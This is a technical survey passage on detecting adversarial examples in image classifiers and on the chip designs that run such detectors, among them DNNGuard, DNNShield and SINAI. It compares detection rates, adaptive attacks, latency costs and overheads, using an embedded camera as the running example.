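Papernot and McDaniel attacked their own nearest-neighbour method by changing an image until its first-layer activations resembled those of an image from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of handwritten digits and 70.0% of house numbers. They argue that the successful images were ambiguous or showed the wrong digit, so a person might misread them too. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 for handwritten digits and 0.1 for house numbers, both well above 8/255. In 2019, Chawin Sitawarin and David Wagner made the attack much stronger by replacing the neighbour count with a smooth function.

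Ma and colleagues added the LID score to the objective of the Carlini-Wagner attack. None of the 1,000 images they tried from each dataset evaded the detector that used all layers, and at most 4.3% evaded a version that used only one layer. But their attack computed LID at a single layer, so it did not target the full detector.

Simpler attacks worked better. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that detection depends on how confident the wrong prediction is, and that LID is ineffective against adversarial examples made with a different network. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also reports evading the detector with high-confidence examples from an attack that did not include LID. Ma and colleagues had described LID mainly as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a complete defence.

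A step that helps an attacker fool the classifier can make it harder to evade the detector, and vice versa. A later attack, introduced in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Oliver Bryniarski and colleagues, 2021), removes the part of each step that would undo progress on the other goal. It completely evaded four published detectors, including one that reads activations, but SafetyNet and Ptolemy were not among them.

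### Activation-based detection in 2025 and 2026

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of a path to a graph. Its nodes are the channels or neurons that respond strongly to an image, and its edges carry the weights between them. A graph neural network then classifies the graph, so the detector belongs to the DNN-based family. For ResNet-20, a small CIFAR-10 classifier, a graph has about 2,300 nodes and 109,000 edges and takes up 5.3 megabytes.

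In their cost analysis, Ben Hmida and colleagues report that this takes 15 to 25 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia V100, but in their measurements it took 16 to 21 seconds. The longer time fits their conclusion that the method currently suits offline analysis, such as investigating an incident. If the camera saved a graph of this size for every frame, it would write 159 megabytes a second.

NeuroTrace achieved an AUC above 99% for all six attacks on CIFAR-10. When the detector was trained only on attacks that use the classifier's gradient and tested on attacks that do not, or the reverse, its accuracy was still at least 96.7%. But the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, nearly ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, which probably makes them easier to detect. Ben Hmida and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack.

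*Statistical Characterization of Deep Neural Network Intermediate Activations for Adversarial Attacks Detection*, a master's thesis by Rezaei (2026), describes a much simpler detector. It measures how much of one layer's activation lies in directions to which the network's weights give little importance. With a threshold meant to reject 2% of harmless images, it reduced the success rate of one strong gradient attack on a large classifier from 100% to 14%. An attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier and one that makes random changes without using gradients both still succeeded about 98% of the time, even though none of the three attacks targeted the detector.

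Rezaei also uses the detector to choose between two classifiers, sending images that look normal to an ordinary network and suspicious ones to an adversarially trained network. When the combination was as accurate on harmless images as the adversarially trained network alone, it sent 12% of them to that network. For the camera, such a system would take 20 milliseconds on those frames and about 11 on average, not counting the detector, but it would have to store two sets of weights. The random-change attack succeeded 88% of the time against the combination, compared with 51% against the adversarially trained network alone.

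*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) corrects labels without a second network. An attacked image often moves only gradually from its true class to the wrong one as it passes through the layers, so when the detector flags an image, the method takes a vote among the middle layers that classify adversarial images most accurately. The vote should add little computation because the activations are already available.

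The best layer to read also depends on where the attack enters. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* studied networks split between a device and a server, and found that altered features from early layers were easier to detect because they differed more from normal features. Altered features from deeper layers looked like ordinary transmission noise.

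## DNNGuard: one chip with a processor core for every family

Ptolemy's additional circuits speed up only one detection method, so they are of little use once an attacker has learned to evade it. DNNGuard, a chip design that Wang and colleagues published in 2020, is meant to run existing detectors from all three families at the same time as the protected model, with less idle hardware and fewer data transfers.

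### One accelerator or two

A manufacturer could add a second accelerator to run a detector network, but it would take up chip area and sit idle whenever the detector isn't running. Running the detector and the network it protects on the existing accelerator avoids this, but ordinary accelerators mostly run one network at a time.

DNNGuard is based on NVDLA, an open-source accelerator from Nvidia with separate engines for convolution, pooling and a few other steps. A processor sends a layer to an engine, waits for a signal that the engine has finished, and sends the next layer. According to NVDLA's documentation, several engines can run at once if their layers do not depend on each other, so one network's pooling could overlap with another's convolution. But networks must take turns on the single convolution engine, and convolution accounts for nearly all the arithmetic.

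DNNGuard instead divides one accelerator between the two networks and changes the division as they run. Suppose the camera's detector is a ResNet-18, with 1.8 billion MACs per image, and the accelerator has 512 processing elements that each do a billion MACs a second. With 8-bit weights, arithmetic is the bottleneck, and the times are:

| Use of the 512 processing elements | Detector finishes after | Classifier finishes after |
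|---|---|---|
| Classifier only, no defence | – | 8.0 ms |
| Both networks in turn, detector first | 3.5 ms | 11.5 ms |
| Fixed split, 384 for the classifier and 128 for the detector | 14.1 ms | 10.7 ms |
| 256 each, then all 512 for the classifier | 7.0 ms | 11.5 ms |

The fixed split is slowest because three quarters of the chip is idle for the last 3.4 milliseconds. A split that gave the detector about 156 elements would also finish in 11.5 milliseconds, but only for this pair of networks. If the manufacturer later switched to a detector half the size, the classifier would still take 11.5 milliseconds, although the whole chip could run both networks in 9.8.

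By this calculation, running the networks in turn is as fast as dividing the chip flexibly. In practice, many layers are too small to occupy 512 processing elements, and sometimes the elements have to wait for weights from memory. A second network can use the idle elements.

### What each family needs from the chip

A flexible accelerator is enough for most DNN-based detectors, but not for the other two families:

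| Family | Example | Work for the accelerator | Work for a general processor | Data they exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-DNN | Median filter | Classifier passes | Sorting the pixels in each window | Original and filtered image |
| DNN-based | Small detector network | Both networks | Unusual layers | Usually little |
| Hybrid | Random forest on activations | Classifier, sometimes a second network | Sorting, distances, decision trees | Activations |

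Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2024), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, explain that neural network accelerators generally follow a fixed sequence of steps, without conditional branches. This suits convolution, which does the same operations for every image. A decision tree consists almost entirely of conditional branches, because the result of each comparison determines which comparison comes next.

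Most devices already have a general processor, but it usually exchanges data with the accelerator over the system bus and external memory. A hybrid defence may need this exchange at several network layers for every image. DNNGuard therefore puts a processor core on the same chip as the accelerator and gives it quick access to the accelerator's data. The core uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that chip designers can extend with their own instructions.

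### Reassigning arithmetic units and memory

The arithmetic units in an ordinary NVDLA have a single path for inputs and a single path for results, so they all process the same network. Wang and colleagues add a switch at each end of a processing element. The input switch selects the activations and weights of one network, and the output switch sends the result to that network's running sum. A routing circuit keeps both switches set to the same network, because otherwise a product from the detector could be added to one of the classifier's sums.

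DNNGuard also changes the on-chip memory. Ordinary accelerators give each buffer a fixed role, such as holding a layer's input, and data pass through in one direction. A detector that needs the classifier's features then has to work on a copy. DNNGuard's memory is split into many small banks that the chip can group into input, output and weight buffers for either network. Once the classifier has written a layer's output to a group of banks, both its next layer and the detector can read it there.

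Each bank has four status registers, which record whether it is empty, full, completely written and completely read. They prevent the detector from reading features before the classifier has finished writing them. The classifier must also wait for both readers to finish before it overwrites the bank.

Sharing mainly saves energy. The first stage of ResNet-50 produces 802,816 values. Writing them to DRAM and reading them back for the detector takes 1.6 million accesses. If each access uses as much energy as 200 MACs, this adds 8% to the arithmetic energy of a ResNet-50 pass. With on-chip memory, at about 6 MACs per access, it adds only 0.2%. But the values occupy 0.8 megabytes even at one byte each, which is more than many small accelerators can hold. Such a chip has to pass the values on in pieces, and the two networks must then keep pace with each other.

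A scheduler inside the accelerator controls the switches and banks. Wang and colleagues add configuration, data and control instructions that let a program set how the scheduler divides the chip. The scheduler also monitors the status registers and starts each step when its data are ready. When a step needs the processor core, the scheduler places a request in an event queue, and the core returns its result the same way.

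The compiler can work out the division in advance because both networks perform the same steps for every image. For each number of processing elements it tries, it chooses a buffer size and estimates the running time in a simulator, then keeps the fastest combination. The search is heuristic, so it may miss the best division.

### When the detector should finish

The scheduler gives the detector enough resources to finish before the classifier. Otherwise, the system might act on a wrong label before the detector flags the input. For example, if a car has already accelerated because of a false speed-limit sign, a warning a few milliseconds later is of little use.

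The chip could also prevent this by holding back the label until the detector has finished, which needs only a few bytes of memory. The order in which the two finish would still affect the delay. In the fixed split above, the label is ready after 10.7 milliseconds, but the chip would have to hold it until 14.1. With flexible division, the detector finishes after 7.0 milliseconds, before the label is ready, so holding back the label adds no delay.

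An early alarm also lets the chip stop the classifier, which still has 56% of its arithmetic left after 7.0 milliseconds. But few camera frames are adversarial, so most alarms are false. If the detector flags 5% of harmless frames and the chip stops the classifier on all of them, those frames lose their labels and the chip saves less than 3% of the classifier's arithmetic, while the detector adds 44%.

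The scheduler cannot put every detector first, because a detector that reads the classifier's late layers has to wait for their outputs, no matter how many processing elements it gets.

### A support vector machine on the chip

DNNGuard could run a hybrid defence such as SafetyNet, which applies a support vector machine to rounded activations. Suppose SafetyNet protects VGG19 and reads its last hidden layer, which has 4,096 neurons.

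The accelerator first runs VGG19 up to this layer and can use all its processing elements because there is no second network. When the output is complete, the status registers change and the scheduler sends a request to the processor core. The core reads the 4,096 values from the shared banks and rounds each to one bit, while the accelerator computes VGG19's final layer from the same banks. The final layer takes about 0.4 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent fetching 4.1 million one-byte weights at 10 gigabytes a second.

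Meanwhile, the core compares the 4,096-bit code with the stored support vectors. With 10,000 vectors, this takes 41 million bit comparisons. A 64-bit core handles 64 at a time, so it needs 640,000 steps, which take 2.6 milliseconds at four instructions per step and a billion instructions a second. The core then computes the weighted sum and sends the result to the scheduler, which by then has held the label for more than two milliseconds and either releases it or raises an alarm.

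The accelerator could calculate the same distances with a matrix product, which would need less than 0.1 milliseconds of arithmetic. But if it stores every bit as a whole byte, the support vectors grow from 5 to 41 megabytes and take 4.1 milliseconds to fetch. The slower processor is then the better choice.

DNNGuard's shared memory saves little time here, because 4,096 values transfer quickly even without it. The processor core matters more, but it might be too slow for hybrid defences that sort as much as Ptolemy does.

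### A 1.42× speed-up over another defended chip

Wang and colleagues tested DNNGuard with six protected networks and three detection networks. On average, it ran 1.42 times as fast as the design they compared it with.

That design also runs a defence, with a large NVDLA for the protected model and a small one for the detector. Together they have as many processing elements and as much on-chip memory as DNNGuard. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of flexible division and shared data, but not what the defence adds to an undefended classifier. In the example with 512 processing elements, flexible division is 1.22 times as fast as the fixed split, but it takes 11.5 milliseconds, 1.44 times the 8.0 milliseconds that the classifier takes alone.

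According to reading notes on the paper by Wang and colleagues, flexible allocation improved performance by about 18.4%, and better data communication improved it by 32.1%. Multiplied together, these gains would give a speed-up of 1.56×, so they probably overlap or come from different averages. The scheduler and the management of memory and processing elements account for about 9.9% of the chip's power. If everything else used the same power as before, the chip would draw 11% more power but finish in 30% less time, so the energy per image would fall by 22%. The true saving may be smaller, because busier processing elements draw more power.

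According to the same notes, nearly all the processing elements are busy when the chip has between 64 and 256 of them. Performance keeps rising up to 2,048 elements, but less than in proportion to their number. At a billion MACs a second each, 256 elements could run ResNet-50 and the ResNet-18 detector in 23 milliseconds, which is fast enough for the camera.

An FPGA prototype would be much slower. In *Bare-Metal RISC-V + NVDLA SoC for Efficient Deep Learning Inference* (2025), Kumar, Kumar M and colleagues combine NVDLA with a small RISC-V core and note that NVDLA runs below 100 megahertz in practical FPGA versions. At 100 megahertz, the same 256 elements would need 230 milliseconds per frame. FPGA prototypes can also make memory look faster relative to arithmetic than it would be on a finished chip, because their arithmetic runs more slowly while their DRAM runs at about the normal speed.

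DRAM bandwidth is the main limit on what larger buffers can achieve, according to the notes. AlexNet and VGG16 were the most sensitive to it because of their large fully connected layers. The camera could be limited in the same way. With four-byte weights, fetching the weights of ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 at 10 gigabytes a second takes about 15 milliseconds, longer than the 11.5 milliseconds of arithmetic, so reassigning processing elements would gain nothing. The processor core can be modest, because a cache larger than 256 kilobytes made no difference to the defences tested.

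*HASI* (2021), which presents a competing design, objects that DNNGuard's separate detection classifier takes a lot of computation. The objection is fair for large detectors, since DNNGuard runs every MAC that the detector requires. Better scheduling can hide some of the time these MACs take, but it can't reduce their number.

DNNGuard is also only as robust as the detector it runs. An attacker who can evade a detector on a GPU can evade it on this chip too. Because the chip is programmable, its owner can later install another detector, as long as the new one runs within the time limit.

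Wang and colleagues say that putting the processor and accelerator on one chip also protects information, but they do not test this with an attack. Lee and colleagues describe how someone with physical access can read or change data on the connection between an accelerator and its external memory. Shared features that stay on the chip are safe from this, but both networks' weights still come from external memory, where an attacker could alter the detector's. Malicious software with full control of the processor could also ignore the alarm.

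### Networks with many zeros

A newer design from the same group, sDNNGuard (2024), also supports sparse networks, in which many weights or activations are zero. Multiplying by zero adds nothing to a sum, so hardware that skips these multiplications saves time. The ResNet-18 detector would need about 450 million MACs instead of 1.8 billion if three quarters of its weights were zero and the chip could skip them all.

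Sparse networks also need a different storage format that lists only the non-zero values and their positions. For example, if two of eight one-byte weights are non-zero, the format takes up three bytes, two for the values and one with a bit for each of the eight positions. The chip has to convert between this format and the ordinary one when a dense network and a sparse one share data. Wang and colleagues assign this conversion to the processor core.

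A program can convert the weights once, in advance. Activations change with every image, and ResNet-50's convolutional layers produce about 11 million of them. A core that converted one value per cycle at 1 gigahertz would need 11 milliseconds, which is longer than the classifier takes. The conversion is practical only for some layers, or on a core that handles several values at once.

Wang and colleagues again report an average speed-up of 1.42× over existing accelerators. The two chips may still differ in speed, because the workloads now include sparse networks and the comparison may use different accelerators.

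### Robust networks with many branches

A designer can also make the protected model itself more robust instead of adding a detector. Neural architecture search automates part of this by trying many ways of connecting layers and keeping those that perform well against adversarial examples. Like adversarial training, it needs no additional network at inference.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out in *NASGuard* that the resulting networks often run slowly. Most layers in an ordinary network form a single chain, but the search tends to produce networks in which the data split into several branches of small layers and later rejoin. Suppose a block has four branches and each can keep only 128 of an accelerator's 512 processing elements busy. Running the branches one at a time uses a quarter of the accelerator's capacity, so it takes four times as long as the MAC count suggests.

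NASGuard runs several branches side by side. One branch may need a lot of arithmetic while another mostly moves data, as a pooling layer does, so the design balances the two kinds of work. It also uses the network's structure to predict how long each part will take, so that it can fetch the next data in time.

On average, NASGuard ran these robust networks 1.74 times as fast as an ordinary accelerator. Because the comparison uses the same networks on both chips, it does not show whether a robust network on NASGuard is as fast as a conventional one of equal accuracy.

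### Commercial chips with several kinds of processor

Much of DNNGuard's hardware is now common in commercial products. The Rockchip RK3588S, for example, combines Arm processor cores, a GPU and a neural processing unit (NPU), which is an accelerator built into a larger chip. Its NPU has three cores, which can work together on one network or run different networks.

Giving ResNet-50 two cores and the ResNet-18 detector one would balance the work well. If ResNet-50's work divides evenly between its two cores, each would do about 2.05 billion MACs per image, and the detector core would do 1.8 billion. The detector would finish first and the three cores would be busy 96% of the time, so DNNGuard's finer division would gain almost nothing for this pair of networks.

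Nvidia's Jetson computers offer a similar choice. On a Jetson NX, a developer can switch on the deep-learning accelerator and give the number of the core that should run the network, according to *Unable to use DLA cores in nvinfer*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. A developer could therefore put the detector on one accelerator core and the classifier on another or on the GPU. However, these assignments apply to whole cores, and developers usually make them before the program starts.

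Commercial chips are less suitable for detectors that read the classifier's activations. Their compilers often merge neighbouring layers to save memory traffic, so some intermediate values never reach memory. A developer can declare a layer's activations as an additional output, but the chip then typically writes them to DRAM for the other processor to read. DNNGuard's shared banks avoid this DRAM write, but only the manufacturer can add such banks to a commercial chip.

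Software can make up for part of the difference. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2023), a review of defences for deep learning, concludes that methods designed together with their hardware outperform software-only methods. But a new chip is expensive to develop, so Joo and colleagues relied on software running on an ordinary Jetson.

Embedded GPUs may ignore the priorities that the processor assigns to its tasks. A detector that shares the GPU with other networks can then have to wait for less urgent work, so its average time is a poor predictor of whether the alarm will arrive within the camera's 33-millisecond limit.

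Commercial chips can also protect the detector from other software on the device. Security Boulevard (2026) describes ASGARD, a system that gives an isolated environment on the RK3588S direct access to the NPU. It adds negligible delay, partly because it groups operations so that the chip switches less often between the isolated environment and the rest of the system. It required no changes to proprietary software from Rockchip or Arm. ASGARD protects neural networks on the device and does not detect adversarial examples, but a manufacturer could run a detector in the same environment to make it harder for malicious software to switch the detector off.

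## DNNShield: repeated inference with randomly removed weights

DNNShield, a design from Ohio State University, classifies each image once in the normal way and then at least once more while ignoring some of the protected model's weights. It flags the image if the outputs differ too much. Unlike DNNGuard, which makes room on the chip for a second network, DNNShield doesn't need one. Feature squeezing makes a similar comparison but alters the image instead of the model.

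DNNShield is hard to place in any of the three families. It adds no network and no classical machine learning, so it would count as a non-DNN defence, but nearly all its extra computation is running neural network layers. In the cost formula, m is at least 2, but the later passes can take less time than the first because the chip skips the removed weights. Samavatian and colleagues published DNNShield in 2022. Its 2021 predecessor, *HASI*, had the same detection rates and almost the same overhead.

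### From noisy passes to a decision

The first pass uses all the weights and produces a vector of class probabilities. DNNShield measures the model's confidence by how many standard deviations the highest raw class score lies above the average score. This confidence determines how many weights DNNShield may ignore in the next, noisy pass. DNNShield then calculates the L1 distance between the probability vectors from the two passes.

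DNNShield compares the distance with four thresholds, t₁′ < t₁ < t₂ < t₂′. After one noisy pass, it classifies the image as harmless if the distance is below t₁′ and as adversarial if it is above t₂′. Otherwise, it runs another noisy pass and compares the average of all distances so far with t₁ and t₂, which are closer together and so leave fewer images undecided. It repeats this step until it reaches a decision or has run M noisy passes. Samavatian and colleagues used 4 and 8 for M. If an image is still undecided after M passes, DNNShield classifies it as harmless.

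Suppose the thresholds are 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.6. DNNShield accepts an image with a distance of 0.2 after one noisy pass. If the first distance is 0.9 and the second is 0.4, the average is 0.65 and DNNShield accepts the image after two passes. An image whose distances all stay close to 0.9 goes through every noisy pass before DNNShield accepts it.

### Removing more weights when the model is confident

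An ordinary adversarial image lies close to the border of its wrong class, so a small error in the calculation can change its label. Changing the label of a high-confidence adversarial image needs a large error, which would also change the labels of many harmless images that the model is unsure about.

Samavatian and colleagues showed this by adding errors to the activations of VGG16. Fixed error rates below 50% detected very few adversarial images. A rate of 100% detected most of them but also flagged 80% of harmless images. Adjusting the errors to the model's confidence gave a high detection rate with few false alarms.

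They explain this with a formula for how much random noise a classifier can tolerate:

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(P₁) − Φ⁻¹(P₂)]

P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. R is the distance an image can move without changing its label. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.005, R is 2.45σ, but with 0.6 and 0.3 it is only 0.39σ. A harmless image with a confident label should therefore withstand much stronger noise than an image with an uncertain one. The formula applies to noise in the image, not to missing weights, so it motivates the design but doesn't guarantee that the design works.

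Ignoring weights at random led to false alarms on more than 90% of harmless images, because the model sometimes lost large, important weights. DNNShield instead draws a random share for each filter, up to the limit set by the confidence, and ignores that share of the filter's weights, starting with the smallest. A filter with eight weights might lose its two smallest in one pass and its four smallest in the next. This fixed order keeps false alarms low but gives an attacker fewer possibilities to prepare for.

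### Why random sparsity is slow on ordinary hardware

Accelerators for sparse networks can skip removed weights, but many rely on a fixed pattern of removals prepared in advance, and DNNShield's pattern changes with every pass. Ordinary GPU software generally doesn't skip removed weights.

Removing different numbers of weights from different filters causes further delays. Suppose an accelerator processes four filters at a time, and four of eight filters have 8 weights left while the others have 3. If each group contains both kinds, both groups take 8 cycles, for a total of 16. If the scheduler groups similar filters together, the groups take 8 and 3 cycles, for a total of 11.

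DNNShield's software does this sorting. Before deployment, it prepares a table of thresholds for each filter, with one threshold for each share of weights the filter might lose. During operation, it draws the random shares, looks up the thresholds and marks the remaining weights in a bit mask. ResNet-50 has 25.5 million weights, so a processor that compared one weight with its threshold per nanosecond would need about 25 milliseconds for every noisy pass. To avoid this delay, the processor has to compare many weights at once or prepare later layers while the accelerator runs earlier ones.

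The accelerator has a switch in front of each multiply-accumulate unit. The switch uses the bit mask to select, from upcoming input data, the value that belongs to the filter's next remaining weight. In an example with four units, this raises the average number of useful multiplications per cycle from 2 to 3.5.

Samavatian and colleagues built DNNShield on an FPGA, using an open-source accelerator from Xilinx. The overhead was 1.53× for ResNet-50 and 2× for VGG16. Software alone had an overhead of 2.43× to 4.47× on a desktop processor and 15× to 25× on a GPU. The GPU overhead was high mainly because DNNShield calls a slow random-number function for every filter, and better software could probably reduce it considerably. The hardware support for missing weights cut the overhead by only 15% and 30% for the two networks, compared with the same accelerator without it.

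Samavatian and colleagues report that the additions to the chip increase its area by less than 2.65% and its power by less than 5.1%. In their detailed measurements, use of each type of FPGA resource rose by at most 1.1%, and total power rose by 4%, from 6.29 to 6.55 watts. Because inference also takes longer, ResNet-50 uses about 1.6 times as much energy per image.

### Detection rates

Samavatian and colleagues tested DNNShield on ImageNet against variants of the Carlini-Wagner attack and of EAD, a related attack that favours changing fewer pixels. The table shows some of the detection rates, with feature squeezing for comparison:

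| Attack | VGG16, feature squeezing | VGG16, DNNShield | ResNet-50, feature squeezing | ResNet-50, DNNShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, fewest changed values | 100% | 67% | 100% | 82% |
| Carlini-Wagner, lower confidence | 84% | 91% | 89% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 6% | 84% | 48% | 89% |
| EAD, high confidence | 4% | 78% | 46% | 88% |
| Average of all 14 variants | 55% | 86% | 79% | 88% |
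| False positives | 6% | 6% | 3% | 6% |

DNNShield's advantage is greatest against high-confidence attacks, which had already defeated feature squeezing. On ResNet-50, part of its nine-point lead may come from flagging twice as many harmless images. At a false-positive rate of 6%, the camera would raise about 6,500 false alarms an hour. The tests did not include PGD or AutoAttack, so they cover only one style of attack.

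### An adaptive attack on the output probabilities

To evade DNNShield, an attacker needs an adversarial image whose output remains stable when weights are missing. Samavatian and colleagues tried to produce one by copying the class probabilities of a harmless image x_t from another class. They searched for the image x′ that minimises

c · f(x′, t) + β · ‖y(x′) − y(x_t)‖₁ + ‖x′ − x₀‖²,

where f measures how far x′ is from fooling the classifier into class t, y gives the class probabilities, x₀ is the original image and c is a weight. A larger β puts more emphasis on copying the probabilities.

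With β at 0.1, detection fell to 81% for VGG16 and 39% for ResNet-50. The changes were clearly visible, equivalent to about 27/255 and 31/255 per value if spread evenly. The attack fooled the classifier on only 58% of images for VGG16 and 31% for ResNet-50, so about 19% of all attempts on ResNet-50 both fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

The attack was nearly as effective with a smaller β of 0.01. It always fooled ResNet-50, and DNNShield missed 16% of the images. The average change was equivalent to only 5.6/255 per value, so visible distortion can't be relied on to reveal the attacks that DNNShield misses.

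This attack doesn't include the noisy passes. A more direct attack would run the image through many randomly thinned copies of the network and lower the average L1 distance. Samavatian and colleagues tried something similar with EOT and report that it failed to produce adversarial images, but give no figures. Each thinned copy is an ordinary network with a usable gradient, so an attacker who averages over more copies may still succeed.

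### What a frame costs

For more than 80% of harmless images, one noisy pass is enough, and fewer than 10% need more than two. The camera's time per frame therefore varies with the image. If the 1.53× for ResNet-50 corresponds to a single noisy pass, that pass takes 5.3 milliseconds. It takes nearly 10 if DNNShield removes hardly any weights. The averages below assume that 80% of frames need one noisy pass, 10% need two and 10% need the maximum:

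| Noisy passes | Time per frame at 5.3 ms per noisy pass | Time per frame at 10 ms per noisy pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 ms | 20 ms |
| 2 | 21 ms | 30 ms |
| 4 | 31 ms | 50 ms |
| 8 | 52 ms | 90 ms |
| Average, at most 4 | 17 ms | 24 ms |
| Average, at most 8 | 20 ms | 28 ms |

All the averages are below the camera's limit of 33 milliseconds, but some of the slowest frames exceed it. The published 1.53× may already be an average that includes frames with several noisy passes. If so, each noisy pass would take less time, and the slowest frame would take about 25 milliseconds with a maximum of four passes and 34 with a maximum of eight. Either way, the slowest frame stays within the limit with a maximum of four passes but not with eight, as long as DNNShield removes enough weights.

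An occasional slow frame does little harm if the camera can store the next one briefly. A frame that takes 52 milliseconds puts the camera 19 milliseconds behind schedule, and each ordinary 15-millisecond frame makes up 18, so the camera catches up after two ordinary frames. But if every frame took 52 milliseconds, the camera would fall more than half a second behind for each second of video.

*DeepMTD* (Song, Yan and Tan, 2021) applies early stopping to a defence that uses several models, reducing inference time by a factor of up to 5. As with DNNShield, the saving depends on the input, so a designer can't count on it for every frame.

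### Forcing the slowest path

An attacker can exploit this dependence on the input. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews attacks that aim to slow a network down rather than cause errors. Many of them target networks that save computation by stopping early or skipping layers on easy images. ILFO, one of the first, used small perturbations to undo up to 100% of this saving. DeepSloth reduced the benefit of early stopping by 90 to 100%.

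The attacker may need little information about the system. In *GateDrain*, Gu and colleagues studied a system in which a small network sends uncertain images to the cloud, and they also tested an attacker who could see only whether an image was sent. Trying up to 30 random perturbations per image raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 88.5%. A single perturbation, prepared in advance and added to every image, raised it from about 46% to 79%. The response time can reveal the route, because the cloud network takes about 20 times as long as the small one. DNNShield's response time could similarly reveal the number of noisy passes.

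Samavatian and colleagues did not test a latency attack, but an attacker might be able to slow DNNShield in two ways. The attacker could look for an image whose average L1 distance lies between t₁ and t₂. Further noisy passes would stabilise the average within this undecided range, so DNNShield would run the maximum number of passes. The attacker could also lower the model's confidence, as in *GateDrain*. DNNShield would then ignore fewer weights, and every noisy pass would take longer. An image that did both could take up to 50 milliseconds with a maximum of four noisy passes and 90 milliseconds with a maximum of eight.

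The first method could also help an attacker who wants a wrong label, because DNNShield treats undecided images as harmless. An adversarial image that stayed in the undecided range would escape detection as well as cause the maximum number of passes.

The simplest protection is a lower cap on computation. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, an attacker can't evade a cap as they could a detector for latency attacks, because a cap doesn't need to recognise the attack. But it also cuts short the processing of harmless inputs that need more computation.

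Limiting DNNShield to two noisy passes would keep the camera's processing time at or below 30 milliseconds per frame, even if DNNShield removed no weights. The limit would barely reduce detection in the published tests, where the attacks' success rate fell quickly over the first one or two noisy passes and then hardly changed. But none of those attacks was designed to keep DNNShield undecided. DNNShield could catch such attacks by flagging every image that is still undecided after two passes, but this could also flag up to another 10% of harmless images, or about 10,800 frames an hour.

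*GateDrain* reports a similar trade-off for a cap on the number of images that unverified users can send to the cloud. Gu and colleagues simulated a cloud server close to its capacity, with half of the images coming from attackers. Without the cap, the 99th-percentile response time for harmless cloud requests rose more than tenfold. The cap prevented nearly all long delays, but images over the limit kept the small network's label, which lowered the estimated accuracy on harmless images from 89.7% to 85.5%.

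### Approximate multipliers and random precision

DNNShield grew out of defences that make the network's arithmetic less exact in a single pass. Defensive approximation, which Amira Guesmi and colleagues proposed in 2021, replaces the accelerator's multipliers with simpler circuits whose small errors are supposed to disrupt the attacker's carefully tuned perturbation. These circuits can be smaller and use less energy than exact ones, so the overhead can be close to 1× or lower.

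In the same year, Yonggan Fu and colleagues proposed 2-in-1, an accelerator that switches at random among up to 12 levels of numerical precision, so an attacker doesn't know which version of the network will process the image. The computation needed for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. If a chip uses 4, 8 and 16 bits equally often, the relative amounts are 1, 4 and 16, which average 7. That is 0.44 times as much as a chip that always uses 16 bits, but 1.75 times as much as one that always uses 8. The time limit also has to allow for 16 bits, because the chip may use that precision for any frame.

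Samavatian and colleagues rebuilt both defences for VGG16 and ResNet-50. The defences worked fairly well at low and medium attack confidence, but at high confidence they recovered the correct label for fewer than 20% of adversarial images. Comparing the exact and inexact labels detected more attacks, though still fewer than half at high confidence, and requires a second pass. With one approximate multiplier on ResNet-50, the comparison flagged 15% of adversarial images and 19% of harmless ones, which is worse than guessing.

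An attacker who knows the chip can also reproduce these errors. An approximate multiplier always gives the same result for the same numbers, and 12 precision levels are few enough to include in an attack.

### SINAI: noise that saves computation

Liu, Hou and colleagues, in *SINAI*, report a defence that makes the network faster. In tests on a ResNet-18 for small images, they could add noise to about 90% of the activations, beginning with the smallest, before accuracy on harmless images fell noticeably. SINAI therefore makes a cheap estimate of every activation and recalculates only the important ones exactly. The estimate for a layer with input X is

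Z̃ = W̃PX + b̃.

P is a fixed matrix whose entries are −1, 0 or 1 times a constant, so the chip can shrink the input using only additions and subtractions. W̃ is a small matrix of 4-bit weights, and b̃ is a vector of constants. The chip uses the original 16-bit weights to recalculate the activations whose estimates exceed a threshold. The other activations keep their estimates, and the errors in these act as the noise.

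ResNet-50 on ImageNet tolerates estimates for only about half of its activations. In simulations, it ran 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as on an ordinary accelerator and used about 40% less energy. At that speed, the camera would need about 6 milliseconds per frame. With 87.5% of activations estimated, a larger network for small images ran up to 7.8 times as fast. But the ordinary accelerator uses 16-bit numbers throughout, and the gain would be smaller against a chip that already runs the network with 8-bit numbers.

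The faster of SINAI's two versions selects a fixed number of activations from each group of eight, so its computing time does not depend on the image. The simpler version uses a threshold instead, so an attacker might be able to slow it down with images that push many estimates above the threshold. The faster version increases the area of the processor core by 28% and its power by 53%, compared with 6% and 4% for the simpler version.

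SINAI builds on adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training alone gave ResNet-18 an accuracy of 52.5% under PGD, and adding SINAI raised this to 67.3%. But when the attack also tried to increase the difference between exact and estimated activations, accuracy fell to 56.2%, leaving only 3.7 points of the 14.8-point gain. The version with fixed groups kept a lead of 1.4 points.

Liu and colleagues also report that EOT barely affects SINAI, and attribute this to its noise. However, P and the weights do not change after training, so the same image should give the same output every time. Averaging over repeated runs would then not help an attacker, so the test is weak evidence of robustness. SINAI may be more valuable for its speed than for its added protection.

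### Changing the route through the network

A defence can also vary which layers process an image. *Dynamic layer routing defense for real-time embedded vision* (2025) presents LeapNet, which does this to counter adaptive attacks and avoid unnecessary computation. Unlike DNNShield, which takes longer on difficult images, LeapNet's second version adjusts its routing during operation to maintain the required frame rate. The developers tested it on the road with a traffic-sign recognition system in a car.

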